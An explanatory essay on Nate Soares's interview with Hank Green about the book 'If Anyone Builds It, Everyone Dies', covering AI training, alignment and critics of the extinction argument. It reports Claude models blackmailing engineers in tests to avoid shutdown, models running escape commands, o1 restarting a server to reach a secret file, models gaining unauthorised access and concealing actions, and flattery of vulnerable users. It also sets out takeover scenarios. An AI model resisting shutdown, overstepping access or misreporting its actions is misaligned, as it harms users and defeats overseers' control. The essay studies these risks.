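# Hank Green's conversation with Nate Soares about "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

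## Who was speaking, and what does the book claim?

In late 2025 the American science communicator Hank Green posted *ChatGPT isn't Smart. It's something Much Weirder* on his YouTube channel, which has about three million subscribers. The video is a 76-minute conversation with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had just written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

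The book went on sale in the United States on 16 September 2025 and in Britain two days later. By 3 December, fromjason.xyz had published *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a long, hostile essay responding to Green's video. MIRI apparently viewed the video more favourably, since by April 2026 its page on Soares included it among three selected media appearances.

### The two speakers

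Green explains science and other subjects for a living and is not an AI researcher. He and his brother, the novelist John Green, have made videos together as Vlogbrothers since 2007, and they built the educational company Complexly, whose channels include SciShow and Crash Course. The company's videos had more than two billion views when Green gave MIT's commencement address in May 2025 (MIT News, *3 Questions*, 2025). Many people who watched his conversation with Soares probably first knew him from videos that taught them biology or chemistry.

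His other remarks on AI do not fit into one camp. The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty* recounts that when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, Green scrolled through the results and asked for a single reason why the product should exist. He objected to wasting money and attention on clips of Martin Luther King Jr. using teenage slang. On the podcast Control Alt Speech he raised a much stranger worry, telling the host, Mike Masnick, that he kept trying to make a video called "Will Computers Ever Suffer?" and kept finding it hard. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m mortified’*, reported that Green apologised in August 2026 for relying too heavily on ChatGPT in his own work.

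Soares worked as an engineer at Google before joining MIRI's research team in April 2014, according to *Nate Soares*, his speaker's biography at ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. He was the main author of most of MIRI's technical agenda from those years, and of "Corrigibility", a paper on how to build an AI that would let its operators correct it or switch it off. He and Yudkowsky credit that paper with introducing the term "alignment problem". He became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, and in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* he described the job at the time as leading an organisation that studied "technical problems of long-term AI safety".

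MIRI has since turned towards policy work and public persuasion, which explains why its president was talking to a YouTuber. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, reviewed its record in the online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, speaking personally and not for the institute. Sabien rated the early theoretical work on agency a clear success and thought a larger research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet, but said the push produced "(essentially) nothing". More recently, donors' money had paid for a team working on government policy, and for the book and its launch campaign. By the time he spoke to Green, Soares had spent a decade on the theory of the problem and was mainly trying to persuade the public that nobody had solved it.

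MIRI reported that within days of publication the two authors had appeared on CNN, ABC News Live and *War Room*, the programme of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The book entered the *New York Times* lists at number seven for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction. Soares also recorded long interviews with podcasters, including Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Talking to Green let Soares reach a different audience from Bannon's, one that fromjason.xyz describes as largely left-wing.

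One viewer, in a note on *ChatGPT isn't Smart. It's something Much Weirder*, remembered Soares speaking near the end of the conversation about acquaintances inside the AI companies who behave as if they had seen a ghost and ask him what they should do about their work. He said he tells them to quit, and then they stop asking. The viewer offered this as "something like" what Soares said, so the wording is not reliable, but it indicates that Soares, who does not build the leading models himself, knows some of the people who do.

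### Four terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a kind of AI that engineers train first to predict text and then to be a useful assistant. The model consists of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers. A computer combines those numbers with what the user has typed to produce a reply, one word fragment at a time.

Training automatically adjusts those numbers until the output scores well. In the first stage, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over a vast body of writing. Later stages use other scores, such as whether human raters preferred one answer to another or whether code ran correctly. Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the general design of the network, but they do not write the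 numbers and mostly cannot tell from them why the model does what it does. Soares and Yudkowsky describe this by saying that modern AI is "grown, not crafted".

Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is separate from ability, because a model might be able to describe its makers' wishes in detail and still act towards some other end. Making the model more capable improves its description but doesn't necessarily change the end it pursues.

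Superintelligence here means AI that is better than people at essentially everything they do by thinking, including scientific research, engineering, strategy, persuasion and the design of better AI. Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, but a chess program that no grandmaster can defeat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares described AI companies as aiming for machines that exceed humans "in all mental tasks". No such system existed when he spoke to Green.

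Green's title is about ChatGPT, but the book's thesis is about far more capable AI. Soares and Yudkowsky do not claim that the chatbots of 2025 could exterminate anyone. They argue that if engineers cannot reliably choose the aims of the models they already train, that is some evidence about what would happen when the same method produces a far more capable model. How strong that evidence is depends on how similar the current and future models would be, which their critics dispute.

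### An "if" and a "then"

The book's central claim, quoted in part in the biographical entry *Nate Soares*, is that if any company or group builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

The book's thesis concerns only loss of control, and it applies to any builder. Soares and Yudkowsky think a careful, well-meaning laboratory would meet the same end as a reckless one, because neither would control what it had made. They are warning about this more than about terrorists or dictators who get hold of a powerful tool. MIRI's policy researchers also worry about human misuse, war between states and permanent authoritarian rule, which their May 2025 research agenda included alongside loss of control.

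Because the claim is restricted to current techniques, it does not in principle cover a superintelligence built by a quite different method, or after a much deeper science of AI had developed. MIRI's underlying view is gloomier. As Sabien understands it, Yudkowsky always thought alignment would be hard even for a machine that people had assembled from parts they thoroughly understood. On this view, training makes alignment harder still by taking that understanding away. A reader can accept the book's thesis without accepting this broader position.

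The book's thesis is conditional. It does not forecast that someone will build superintelligence, and Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the book in the hope that nobody will. In the conversation with Bateman, Soares proposes that the United States, China and other countries act together to stop it. The book is fairly close to a cautionary tale, and the fromjason.xyz essay confuses a conditional claim with a forecast when it says that for Yudkowsky the AI apocalypse is "prophecy" instead. The outline for Soares's October 2025 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking includes a better question, which is whether the "death sentence" is a realistic prediction or a worst-case thought experiment. Soares and Yudkowsky mean it literally as a prediction, but only of what will happen if people build superintelligence, which they can still choose not to do.

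Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it this way, but only a 30% chance that anyone will, perhaps because governments might intervene. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A second reader who is certain that someone will build it, but sees only a 27% chance that it would then kill everyone, arrives at the same total. (These figures are illustrative; neither author proposed them.) The first reader has strong reason to want a government ban, since nearly all the danger lies in the decision to build. The second might prefer that the government fund work on making the machine safe.

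Separating the "if" from the "then" also helps in judging evidence. Someone can doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence and still fully accept the book's conditional claim. Rapid progress in AI makes it more likely that someone will build superintelligence, but by itself it is little evidence that everyone would then die.

Soares and his colleagues do have views on whether the "if" in the book's title will come true. MIRI's policy researchers described the present course of AI development as "likely resulting in catastrophe". This forecast assumes that the course doesn't change, and it needs separate evidence about trends in the technology and what companies and governments seem likely to do.

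### The argument in six steps

Set out in order, the reasoning behind the conditional runs like this:

1. It is possible to build a machine that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task.
2. Present methods do not let the makers of such a machine choose its aims.
3. Its aims will therefore differ from ours.
4. It would have the means to prevail over humanity.
5. By pursuing its aims, it would kill us.
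6. Humanity would get no second try after a failure.

The conclusion needs all of these premises, and people who reject it dispute different ones. Some think machines will not reach that level. Many AI researchers expect they will, but think training will instil roughly the right aims or engineers can correct the wrong ones in time. Others accept that a superintelligence might have alien aims but doubt that intelligence alone would let it defeat eight billion people who control the factories and power stations.

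Much can depend on the later steps of the argument, as an exchange in the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser shows. Sabien had summarised Yudkowsky's view roughly as follows: any system powerful enough to end wars or take people to the stars will be extremely hard to make safe, because it is far easier to create a capable system that does not care about human flourishing than one that does. A critic replied that this seemed reasonable but was not what the book asserts, because an AI could be unsafe without killing everyone. The critic suggested that it could win and "cut a deal with us", leaving people alive but no longer in control of their future. Or it might care about nothing at all and end up as a tool that people could direct, with no aims opposed to ours.

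The critic accused Sabien of defending a modest claim instead of a bold one. Sabien denied that the two claims differed and fully endorsed the book's position. Sabien also warned people against trusting their ability to imagine a way out, since much of MIRI's work is examining such ideas to find where they fail.

That is a fair warning, but it also applies to Soares and Yudkowsky, who are imagining a machine that nobody has seen. The critic demanded that any answer rest on "the actual nuts and bolts details of how actual, physical AI works". For the claim that makers cannot choose an AI's aims, those details begin with training.

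## Why does Soares say nobody chooses what an AI wants?

Engineers choose how to train a model, but Soares argues that this does not let them choose what it ends up pursuing. Viewers' reports are the only evidence here of how he explained this to Green. A viewer who wrote a note on *ChatGPT isn't Smart. It's something Much Weirder* came away agreeing that models are "grown not built", reasoning that people have to understand how a thing works to build it, but can grow it without understanding how it grows. fromjason.xyz remembered Green repeatedly asking questions that Soares did not seem to like or have an answer for.

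Soares made the same case in three interviews that do have transcripts. He spoke to the podcaster Jim Rutt in *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, to Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), and to Krys Boyd in *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2025), from the Dallas public broadcaster KERA.

### Training on a single word

The programming tutorial *how llms learn* (2026) uses the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" as an example. Given the first five words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. It assigns 0.634 to "rug" and only 0.233 to "mat", the word that actually follows.

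The training program turns this into a score called the loss. The usual formula is L = −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word, so here the loss is about 1.46. A model that was certain of "mat" would have a loss of zero. For every number w in the model, the program calculates how the loss would change if w changed slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

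new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η sets the size of the step. If the adjustments raise the probability of "mat" to 0.25, the loss drops to about 1.39, and the program goes on to the next piece of text.

Nobody writes a rule about cats and mats. "Rug" was a sensible guess, and the program lowers its probability only because this text continued differently. After a vast number of such steps, the model predicts text very well, so its numbers must somehow reflect a good deal about grammar, animals and furniture. Soares and Yudkowsky compare the numbers to DNA, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. It is hard to predict a person's behaviour from their genome, and engineers know even less about how a model's numbers produce its behaviour.

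Soares told Green that in the later training of a reasoning model, developers have the model write a long chain of reasoning about a maths problem, then reinforce whatever led to the right answer. The score depends on what the model writes, so two models that write the same things for different reasons get the same score. The score alone therefore provides no basis for selecting one over the other.

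The main practical difference between AI and ordinary software is that a programmer cannot fix a fault in an AI by finding the responsible line and changing it. When ChatGPT flattered its users too much, Soares said, OpenAI could not reduce the flattery directly. The company added an instruction to stop, which in his account largely failed.

Rutt thought Soares was overstating how opaque the models are, since researchers had begun to find recognisable features inside them. Soares answered with the example of Golden Gate Claude. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at a high value, Claude brought up the bridge in its conversations. Soares accepted that this showed some understanding, but thought researchers' understanding had gone from "one out of a hundred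 to two out of a thousand", because the models were growing faster than the research. He pointed to Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that declared its love for the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose and tried to break up his marriage. Sydney was perhaps a hundred times smaller than the models of 2025, and Soares had still seen no paper explaining in detail what had happened inside it.

Anthropic's own interpretability team has since adopted somewhat less ambitious goals. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but had moved over the past year towards work that could help with safety within about eighteen months. Some of this work tries to establish why a model misbehaved. That is useful, but it is a long way from being able to find a faulty line of code and change it.

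### Can a text predictor be intelligent?

Rutt also suggested that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for systems that recombine human writing according to probability. On this view, a model that resists being switched off doesn't want anything and is only repeating the kind of thing people have written.

Soares asked Green to imagine a doctor's note that records giving a patient one millilitre of epinephrine and stops just before the result. The doctor only had to watch the patient and write down what happened, but for a model, predicting the next word requires knowing what epinephrine is and whether a millilitre is a lot. So predicting text can take more understanding than writing it did, and training on human writing does not limit a model to the ability of the average writer, or even the best one.

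The example shows what very good prediction would require, but not how much of that any actual model has. Soares acknowledged that the models of the time were not close to predicting perfectly and that their design might never reach superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends the general point that describing an AI as a predictor of the next word fragment doesn't rule out thought. It argues that a human being, at the same level of description, is a predictor of the next sensation.

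Soares does not claim to know how much of a model's behaviour is imitation. He told Boyd that models in laboratory tests had tried to avoid being shut down, and that it was hard to tell whether they were imitating HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or had worked out that they could not finish a task if they were turned off. The difference may not matter much to the person trying to shut the model down.

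### What "wanting" means

When Soares says that an AI wants something, he is describing its behaviour, not its feelings. He likes an old joke in the field that answers "Can machines think?" with "Can submarines swim?" A submarine moves through water at speed, but English lacks a good verb for doing that without flapping limbs or fins.

Soares gave Rutt the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, and people can predict its moves quite well by saying that it "wants to keep the queen alive", without supposing that it has feelings about the queen. Soares and Yudkowsky tried drafts of the book without the word "want" and found them too awkward. Soares is also wary of "goal-oriented" because it suggests one overriding goal, while he expects the inside of an AI to be "some weird tangled mess".

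He thinks wanting in this sense comes with the ability to do difficult things. To finish a long task, a system has to keep steering towards its goal when something gets in the way or its first plan turns out to be wrong. A robot trained to fetch coffee will learn not to walk in front of a truck, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee if the truck destroys it. Soares told Rutt that ChatGPT in 2025 could do a reasonable job of work that takes a person thirty minutes but not thirty hours. He thought its failure at the longer work was closely tied to its lack of consistent wanting.

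Rutt asked why anyone should care what a language model wants when businesses put it inside ordinary software, which people can read and which sets the goals. Soares replied that this arrangement would not last. He said companies surrounded the models with so much software because the models could not yet take initiative, and the same companies were spending heavily to change that.

Events have mostly supported Soares's view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was deliberately running the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The company blamed its own operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was "willingness to take harmful actions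 in pursuit of a narrow task". In Soares's sense, the models wanted to complete the task. But people had given them that task, so the incidents are weaker evidence that models acquire strange aims of their own.

### Sugar and contraception

Soares worries that an AI will understand what people ask for and do something else. People often imagine the danger as a badly worded wish, in which a genie asked to end cancer kills everyone, since the dead don't get cancer. Soares told Rutt that he would love to have that problem. Before anyone can argue about which aims to give an AI, somebody has to work out how to give it any particular aim, even one as simple as making a lot of diamonds.

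He explains how training could go wrong in this way by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving offspring, and our ancestors had more surviving offspring if they ate well. But selection gave people a taste for sugar, salt and fat, rather than making them care above all about having descendants or enjoy food in proportion to how healthy it is. That taste usually led people to nourishing food in the ancestral environment, but now it also leads them to eat Oreos. People also like sex, which used to result in children, but contraception now lets them have sex without conceiving.

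People now understand why they like sugar, but it tastes just as good. Soares expects that a smarter AI would likewise understand where its wants came from and still have them. He told Boyd that "knowing is not the same as caring". If training rewards answers that people like, a model may come to want things that usually accompany being helpful, such as agreeing with the user. While the model is weak, pursuing those things looks much like helpfulness. A more capable model would have other ways of getting them, just as people had new ways of getting sugar once they could manufacture biscuits.

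Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is a weaker example than it looks. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that sucralose arguably brings people closer to evolution's "goal". Too much sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so a substitute without the calories helps, and nobody is starving because they cannot stop eating it. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to contraception. People invented contraception to have sex without reproducing, even though evolution selected the desire for sex because it led to reproduction.

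### What the odd behaviour can prove

Greenberg pointed out to Soares that chatbots are helpful nearly all the time and that GPT-5 behaved much better than GPT-3. Soares replied that two theories predict this. One is that developers are succeeding in making models care about the right things. The other is that the models care about odd things that happen to coincide with the right ones during training. Similarly, an observer of early humans would have seen them reproducing successfully, but could not have told whether they cared about reproduction or would one day invent the birth control pill. Soares said one has to look at cases where the theories predict different behaviour to tell them apart.

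His main example is chatbots that encourage users who are losing touch with reality. If someone describes such a user to a chatbot and asks what to do, it says the person should get some sleep. But in long conversations with actual users, chatbots have told people that they don't need sleep and that they have made a great discovery. So the model can give the right advice but acts against it. Soares suspects that flattery earned approval during training, when few of the people giving ratings were close to psychosis.

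He has a similar explanation for chatbots that invent court cases when a lawyer asks for a legal brief. A real brief never contains the words "I don't know", so an invented citation is much closer to what a lawyer would have written. Soares can only guess that the early training in prediction is overpowering the later training to follow instructions, because nobody could look inside the chatbot and check.

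His third case is weaker. Soares said that Elon Musk's company xAI retrained its chatbot Grok to be less "woke", and that Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler". But xAI publicly blamed instructions it had added around the underlying model, not the model itself, and people could find and delete those instructions.

Greenberg suggested another explanation for the flattery. The chatbot may have been doing exactly what its scoring rewarded, which was getting the user's approval, much like the game-playing AIs that learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Soares agreed that the line between the two explanations is blurry. The difference matters because better scoring might fix the problem if the developers simply rewarded the wrong thing, but it might not if models tend to pick up easier substitutes even when the scoring is good.

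### Is training as blind as evolution?

Many critics reject the comparison with evolution, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists essays against it by Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope. Evolution had no intentions and could only favour whole organisms by how many descendants they left. Developers choose what a model reads, score its individual answers, test it in new situations and train it again if they dislike the result. Dog breeding seems closer to AI training. People who didn't understand the wolf's brain still bred wolves into animals that are mostly friendly to humans.

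Breeding has its own limits as a comparison, since no breeder has had to control an animal smarter than they were. Soares used dogs to make a gloomier point to Greenberg. People cared about wolves a little, so they changed them into something they liked better. An AI that cared about humans a little might do the same to them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables and analogies where it should give evidence. They have some grounds for this, because if good behaviour fits both of the theories Soares describes and bad behaviour supports the one he holds, it is hard to see how a developer could prove him wrong in the short run. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones, so a person can reject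 Soares's reading of present models without being reassured.

If Soares is right, a model that has learned only to look good in training will tend to stop behaving well in situations unlike its training, and developers can test this now.

### Two findings from 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment close to this test. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several ways to train this behavior out of older models, whose initial training took place before the dilemmas were published.

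They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which the AI always declined to misbehave. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave good ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate, broader audits of its behaviour.

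They then trained the model instead on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI, which faces no temptation itself, gives careful advice. This worked about as well on the original test with roughly one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best on the broader audit. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

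Kutasov and colleagues think the older models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. The models behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports Soares's suspicion that habits from early training persist underneath the later training. It also suggests that Rutt's comparison to a parrot was partly right. But the researchers changed the habit, which counts against Soares's claim to Greenberg that developers only have tools that "shove this stuff under the rug". His description fits the first method, which Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The benefits of the training on advice spread well beyond its examples, so his description doesn't fit that method. However, these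 experiments only measure behaviour, and a model that merely preferred sounding ethical might also do well on them.

Seven months later Lindsey was less encouraging about the same company's models, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also said that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The two findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, while Lindsey described how often it does not. Developers evidently have more influence over a model's aims than Soares suggested when he told Boyd that they grow the models and "take what we get". But they find out which training works by trying many versions and testing the results, and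 they can only test situations they have thought of.

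## Why does he expect extinction, and how sure can he be?

Soares thinks a superintelligent AI with aims that nobody chose would kill everyone on Earth, including people in the remotest parts of the Amazon. No transcript shows how Green questioned him about this, his confidence, or what should be done. Other interviewers raised all three subjects around the same time: Bateman in September 2025, Nate Hagens in November on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), and Boyd in December.

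### Ants under a skyscraper

Soares defines intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it. Someone who runs out of milk predicts which shop will have some and steers towards it, finding another way if the road is closed. A chess program can only steer what happens on a chessboard. A superintelligence would be better than people at steering everything, and Soares thinks this would bring it into conflict with them almost regardless of its goals.

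Soares expects extinction partly because, as he argued to Bateman, nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more resources. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and one whose goal was to have flattering conversations could hold more of them. Both would need electricity, metal and land, which people need too. Soares compares this to building a skyscraper on top of an anthill, which kills the ants even though the builders have nothing against them. In his conversation with Boyd, he described automated factories spreading across the land and power plants capturing the sunlight, while the planet warmed until people could not live on it.

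People might also try to stop the AI by switching it off, launching nuclear weapons or building a rival superintelligence, and being stopped would get in the way of nearly any aim it had. Soares told KERA that once an AI had its own factories and power supply, it might start a pandemic because that would be easier than taking away everyone's computers and checking that nobody was building another AI. He expects it would do this to remove a nuisance, not out of malice.

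Even an AI that wanted something close to helping people might not keep them around. It could prefer to invent a sort of puppet that was easier to help and took fewer resources to look after, much as people replaced horses with cars.

This makes a conflict of interest very plausible, but it doesn't show that nobody would survive. An AI that wanted one cup of coffee would have little reason to take over a planet, and one that cared about people even slightly could leave them a small part of it and lose little. But Soares expects an AI to have a tangle of drives, and the conflict would arise if even one of them could always be better satisfied with more resources. His example of wolves and dogs was meant to show that slight care wouldn't protect us either.

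### How a machine could win

Hagens asked for one or two ways this could happen. Soares first described the companies achieving their stated goal of factories that build robots, which then mine metal and build more factories and data centres. If that loop ever ran without people, the machines would amount to a new species and could outcompete us as we have outcompeted others. His second scenario, which he thought slightly more realistic, was an AI that understood DNA well enough to write its own organisms. One might resemble a human but think faster and have a radio antenna in its head for remote control. He used this to illustrate that something much smarter than us would do things we had thought impossible, not as a specific prediction.

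Hagens, who studies energy and the economy, doubted that machines could manage without the millions of tasks people do or the fragile supply chains that keep the electricity on. Soares agreed that replacing all this would take time. But he pointed out that humans started naked on the savanna, with hands too soft to dig up uranium, and still built nuclear weapons. A machine that thought thousands of times faster could presumably do something similar much sooner.

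Bateman pointed out that early humans, unlike AI, did not have a more powerful species watching them, ready to switch them off. Soares conceded that this gives people a better chance, but still not much of one. He compared predicting how to fight a superintelligence to predicting in 1800 how to fight a modern army.

He is confident that AI would win, though he doesn't know how. As chess programs improve, he told Boyd, it gets harder to predict their next move and easier to predict that they will win. This is a good answer to people who won't believe in the danger without a detailed plan. But chess players start with equal pieces, while a new AI would start on a planet where people own the power stations. A weaker player with enough extra pieces can beat a stronger one, and nobody knows how big humanity's advantage would be.

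### No second try

Soares is optimistic about most technology. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury, and early rocket engines blew up, but the next generation of scientists and engineers learned from these mistakes. He told Bateman that humanity could probably solve alignment too if it had three retries.

Soares accepts that developers can test a method as often as they like on an AI that will not get away if the method fails. But he says they will eventually have to rely on it with an AI that could escape, copy itself and take control of the world's resources. The earlier tests may not show what happens then, because the AI would have a real opportunity for the first time. Soares compared the AI's position to that of a general who realises he has the power to carry out a coup.

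He thinks the tests are already becoming less informative. Researchers gave models a fake article saying the models were about to be shut down, along with a command that would supposedly let them escape. Older models sometimes ran the command. Newer ones were more likely to write that the situation looked like a test and not run the command, which doesn't show what they would do if they believed it was real.

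Bateman asked why governments could not treat an escaped AI like a drug cartel, using police and intelligence agencies to hunt it down. Soares accepted that people might recover from some early escapes, but insisted that they could not recover if the AI were capable enough, and that nobody knows how capable that is. He also doubted that institutions would be as careful as people imagine. Ten years earlier, people had assured him that only trained gatekeepers would ever be allowed to talk to a powerful AI, but companies connected their AIs to the internet as soon as they could.

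His concession matters because surviving a failure gives people something like another try. If AI improves gradually, the last system people could stop would be nearly as capable as the first one they couldn't, so most of what they had learned would still apply. Much less would apply if AI improved in jumps. Soares thinks jumps are quite possible, since a human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's and is only about four times as large, yet only humans have built rockets. He also thinks progress could speed up sharply once AIs can do AI research.

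### Lottery tickets and landing gear

When Hagens asked how he had become so confident, Soares said that a lot of confidence comes from "a certain type of uncertainty". He told a joke about a man who buys a lottery ticket and decides his chance of winning is fifty-fifty, because he will either win or lose. The man has no idea which number will come up, and that should make him confident of losing. Soares said that superintelligence could similarly turn out in a great many ways, and very few of them include happy, healthy, free people.

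The lottery comparison works only if building an AI is something like a random draw. Developers train and test an AI repeatedly rather than picking its aims at random, and Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice showed that such training can change behaviour well beyond the training examples. The dispute is over how much this work improves the odds, which the comparison cannot settle.

A reader could find every step of the argument very plausible and still be far from sure of its conclusion. The book's claim assumes that someone has built a superintelligence, which is the first of the six steps, so five remain. Suppose a reader gives each of the five a 90% chance of being right and treats them as independent. The chance that all five are right is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 99% each, it is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

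However, the steps are not really independent. An AI that could defeat humanity could probably also prevent a second try, so accepting the first claim is a reason to be more willing to accept the second. The chance that all five steps are right could be as high as 90% if they tend to be right or wrong together, or as low as 50% if no two were ever wrong at once.

Soares can also reply that there are many routes to extinction, so it matters less whether any one scenario is realistic. If there were three independent routes, each with a 50% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But the spreading factories, the pandemic and the engineered organisms are not independent, because they all require an AI with the wrong aims. If developers got the aims right, all three would become much less likely.

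Soares does not think people need to be certain to see that they should stop. He asked Hagens to imagine an aeroplane with no landing gear. Some engineers warn that anyone who flies in it will die. The engineers who built it agree that the gear is missing, but plan to make some during the flight and think they have an 80% chance of succeeding. Soares said nobody would board, even if the optimists were arguing about whether the chance was 75% or 98%. Hagens replied that we are already on the plane and never had a say.

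The percentages are estimates attributed to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Soares told Hagens that Amodei put the chance that AI "kills us all" at 25% and that Altman put it at 2%. But *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) quotes Amodei as giving a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Soares's wording was closer to this quote when he told Boyd that company heads thought there was a 25% chance of AI going "horribly wrong".

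The aeroplane analogy is a good argument against accepting a risk just because success is more likely than failure. It leaves out what the passengers would lose by staying at home, and the possibility that another airline will take off with them on board anyway. Many people in the AI industry give the second as their reason for continuing.

### Kaplan and Newport

Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, interviewed Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and now teaches at Stanford. Kaplan said the public now feared that AI systems would come alive, realise people were exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He called this "complete and absolute nonsense".

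Soares doesn't believe that story either. He told Bateman that the problem was "utter indifference", and his argument doesn't require an AI to be alive or to resent anyone. Kaplan makes a better point when he says people should concentrate on near and obvious risks, such as cybersecurity. Soares told Hagens that if AI stopped short of superintelligence, those other problems would remain, but he was fairly optimistic that humanity would muddle through them because people would survive their mistakes and could try again. That is a reason to put extinction first only if someone already thinks it is a serious possibility.

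Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, deals more closely with the argument itself. In *The Case Against Superintelligence*, a response to Yudkowsky's autumn 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, he objects that Yudkowsky simply assumes superintelligence is coming. Newport compares this to a bioethicist who spends twenty years working out how high a fence would have to be to hold a velociraptor, and forgets that nobody knows how to clone dinosaurs. He calls this mistake the "philosopher's fallacy".

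The book's title makes a conditional claim, which could be true even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. But Soares wants a worldwide ban, which would make little sense unless superintelligence were possible fairly soon. He thinks it is, because wealthy companies are openly trying to build it and there have already been several surprising advances. He told Hagens that language models alone probably would not be enough to get there.

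Newport doubts that AI can improve itself in a runaway loop. He argues that a model that learned to write programs from human examples has no way of learning to write a better AI than humans could. He also thought that AI coding had stalled at a disappointing level, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Newport's confidence that there will be no runaway loop now looks premature, though this progress doesn't prove that there will be one.

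Newport also denies that today's systems have aims of their own. Yudkowsky had told Klein about a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server that turned out not to be running. The model found another way into the wider system, restarted the server and made it output the secret file. Newport says the model was probably repeating a workaround that many people had described online. He compares such systems to a golden retriever with a weed whacker strapped to its back, which means no harm but shouldn't be let into the living room.

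Soares worries about AI systems that keep going when something blocks their way, as o1 did, regardless of where it learned to do so. His argument doesn't depend on o1 longing for freedom, and Newport is probably right that it didn't. Newport advises being careful about which tools people give these systems, but companies have since given them many more.

### A number from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade", according to a BBC report that Slashdot relays in *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Gilman gives the period as "this decade", which would leave only a few years. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing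 ‘All Humans’* (2026).

Hubinger and Soares are estimating different things, so comparing their figures may make Soares look more extreme than he is. Soares is estimating the risk if someone builds superintelligence, while Hubinger's figure also allows for the possibility that nobody does so in time. If, for example, the chance of someone building it within ten years were 50%, and AI could kill everyone only in that case, an overall risk of 10% would mean a 20% risk once it existed. That is still far below Soares's estimate, but far above the risk anyone would accept on an aeroplane.

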